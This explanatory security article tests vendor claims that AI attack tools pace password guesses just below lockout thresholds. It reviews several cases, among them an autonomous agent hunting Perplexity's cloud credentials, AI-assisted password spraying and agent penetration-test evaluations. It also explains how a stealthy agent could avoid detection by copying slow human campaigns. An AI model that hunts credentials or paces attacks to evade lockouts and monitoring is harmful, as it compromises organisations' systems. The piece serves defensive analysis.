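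In December 2026 the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for credentials to the company's Amazon cloud services. Related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Organisations can reduce this risk by removing secrets from shared code and replacing any that have leaked, but not by changing a lockout threshold.

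### Do AI tools pace their guesses just below the threshold?

Some security vendors claim that AI tools pace their guesses to stay just below the lockout threshold. The table compares that claim with cases where an agent or AI-assisted attacker tried passwords. "Not stated" means the sources named above do not give the figure.

| Case | Attempts per account | Lockouts | What limited the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
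| ARTEMIS | Not stated | None observed | Supervision and a time limit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's evaluation | Not stated | Not stated | No outside limit reported |
| FortiGate campaign | Not stated | Not stated | Attackers left well-defended networks |
| Mexican water utility | Not stated | Not stated | No password worked |
| Storm-0940 spray with ARTEX | About 460 on average | Nearly 98% of activity | Lockouts, possibly with address blocks |

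None of the five supports the claim. Only one has enough figures to test it, and it is evidence against the claim because the attempts exceeded Entra ID's default allowance about fiftyfold. ARTEMIS is consistent with careful pacing, but also with very little guessing.

The claim is still technically plausible. In the GOAD tests, Cochise spread out its guesses in one run after a warning about lockouts, and NeuroSploit limited its guessing because of a rule in the scaffold. An ordinary script can follow such a rule too, so careful pacing alone would not show that an AI model was involved.

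Staying just below the threshold is also risky for an outsider who cannot see the policy. A capable agent that wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to copy the slowest human-run campaign, which made one guess per account per day.

Vendors could support the claim that a tool adapts to the lockout threshold with login records from several organisations that have different thresholds. If the tool adapts, its wrong guesses should stop at four per observation window where the threshold is five and at nine where it is ten. If they stop at the same number everywhere, the tool is probably using a fixed setting. The records would need to include accounts where the attack failed, because a tool that guesses correctly on the second try stays below the threshold without pacing itself.
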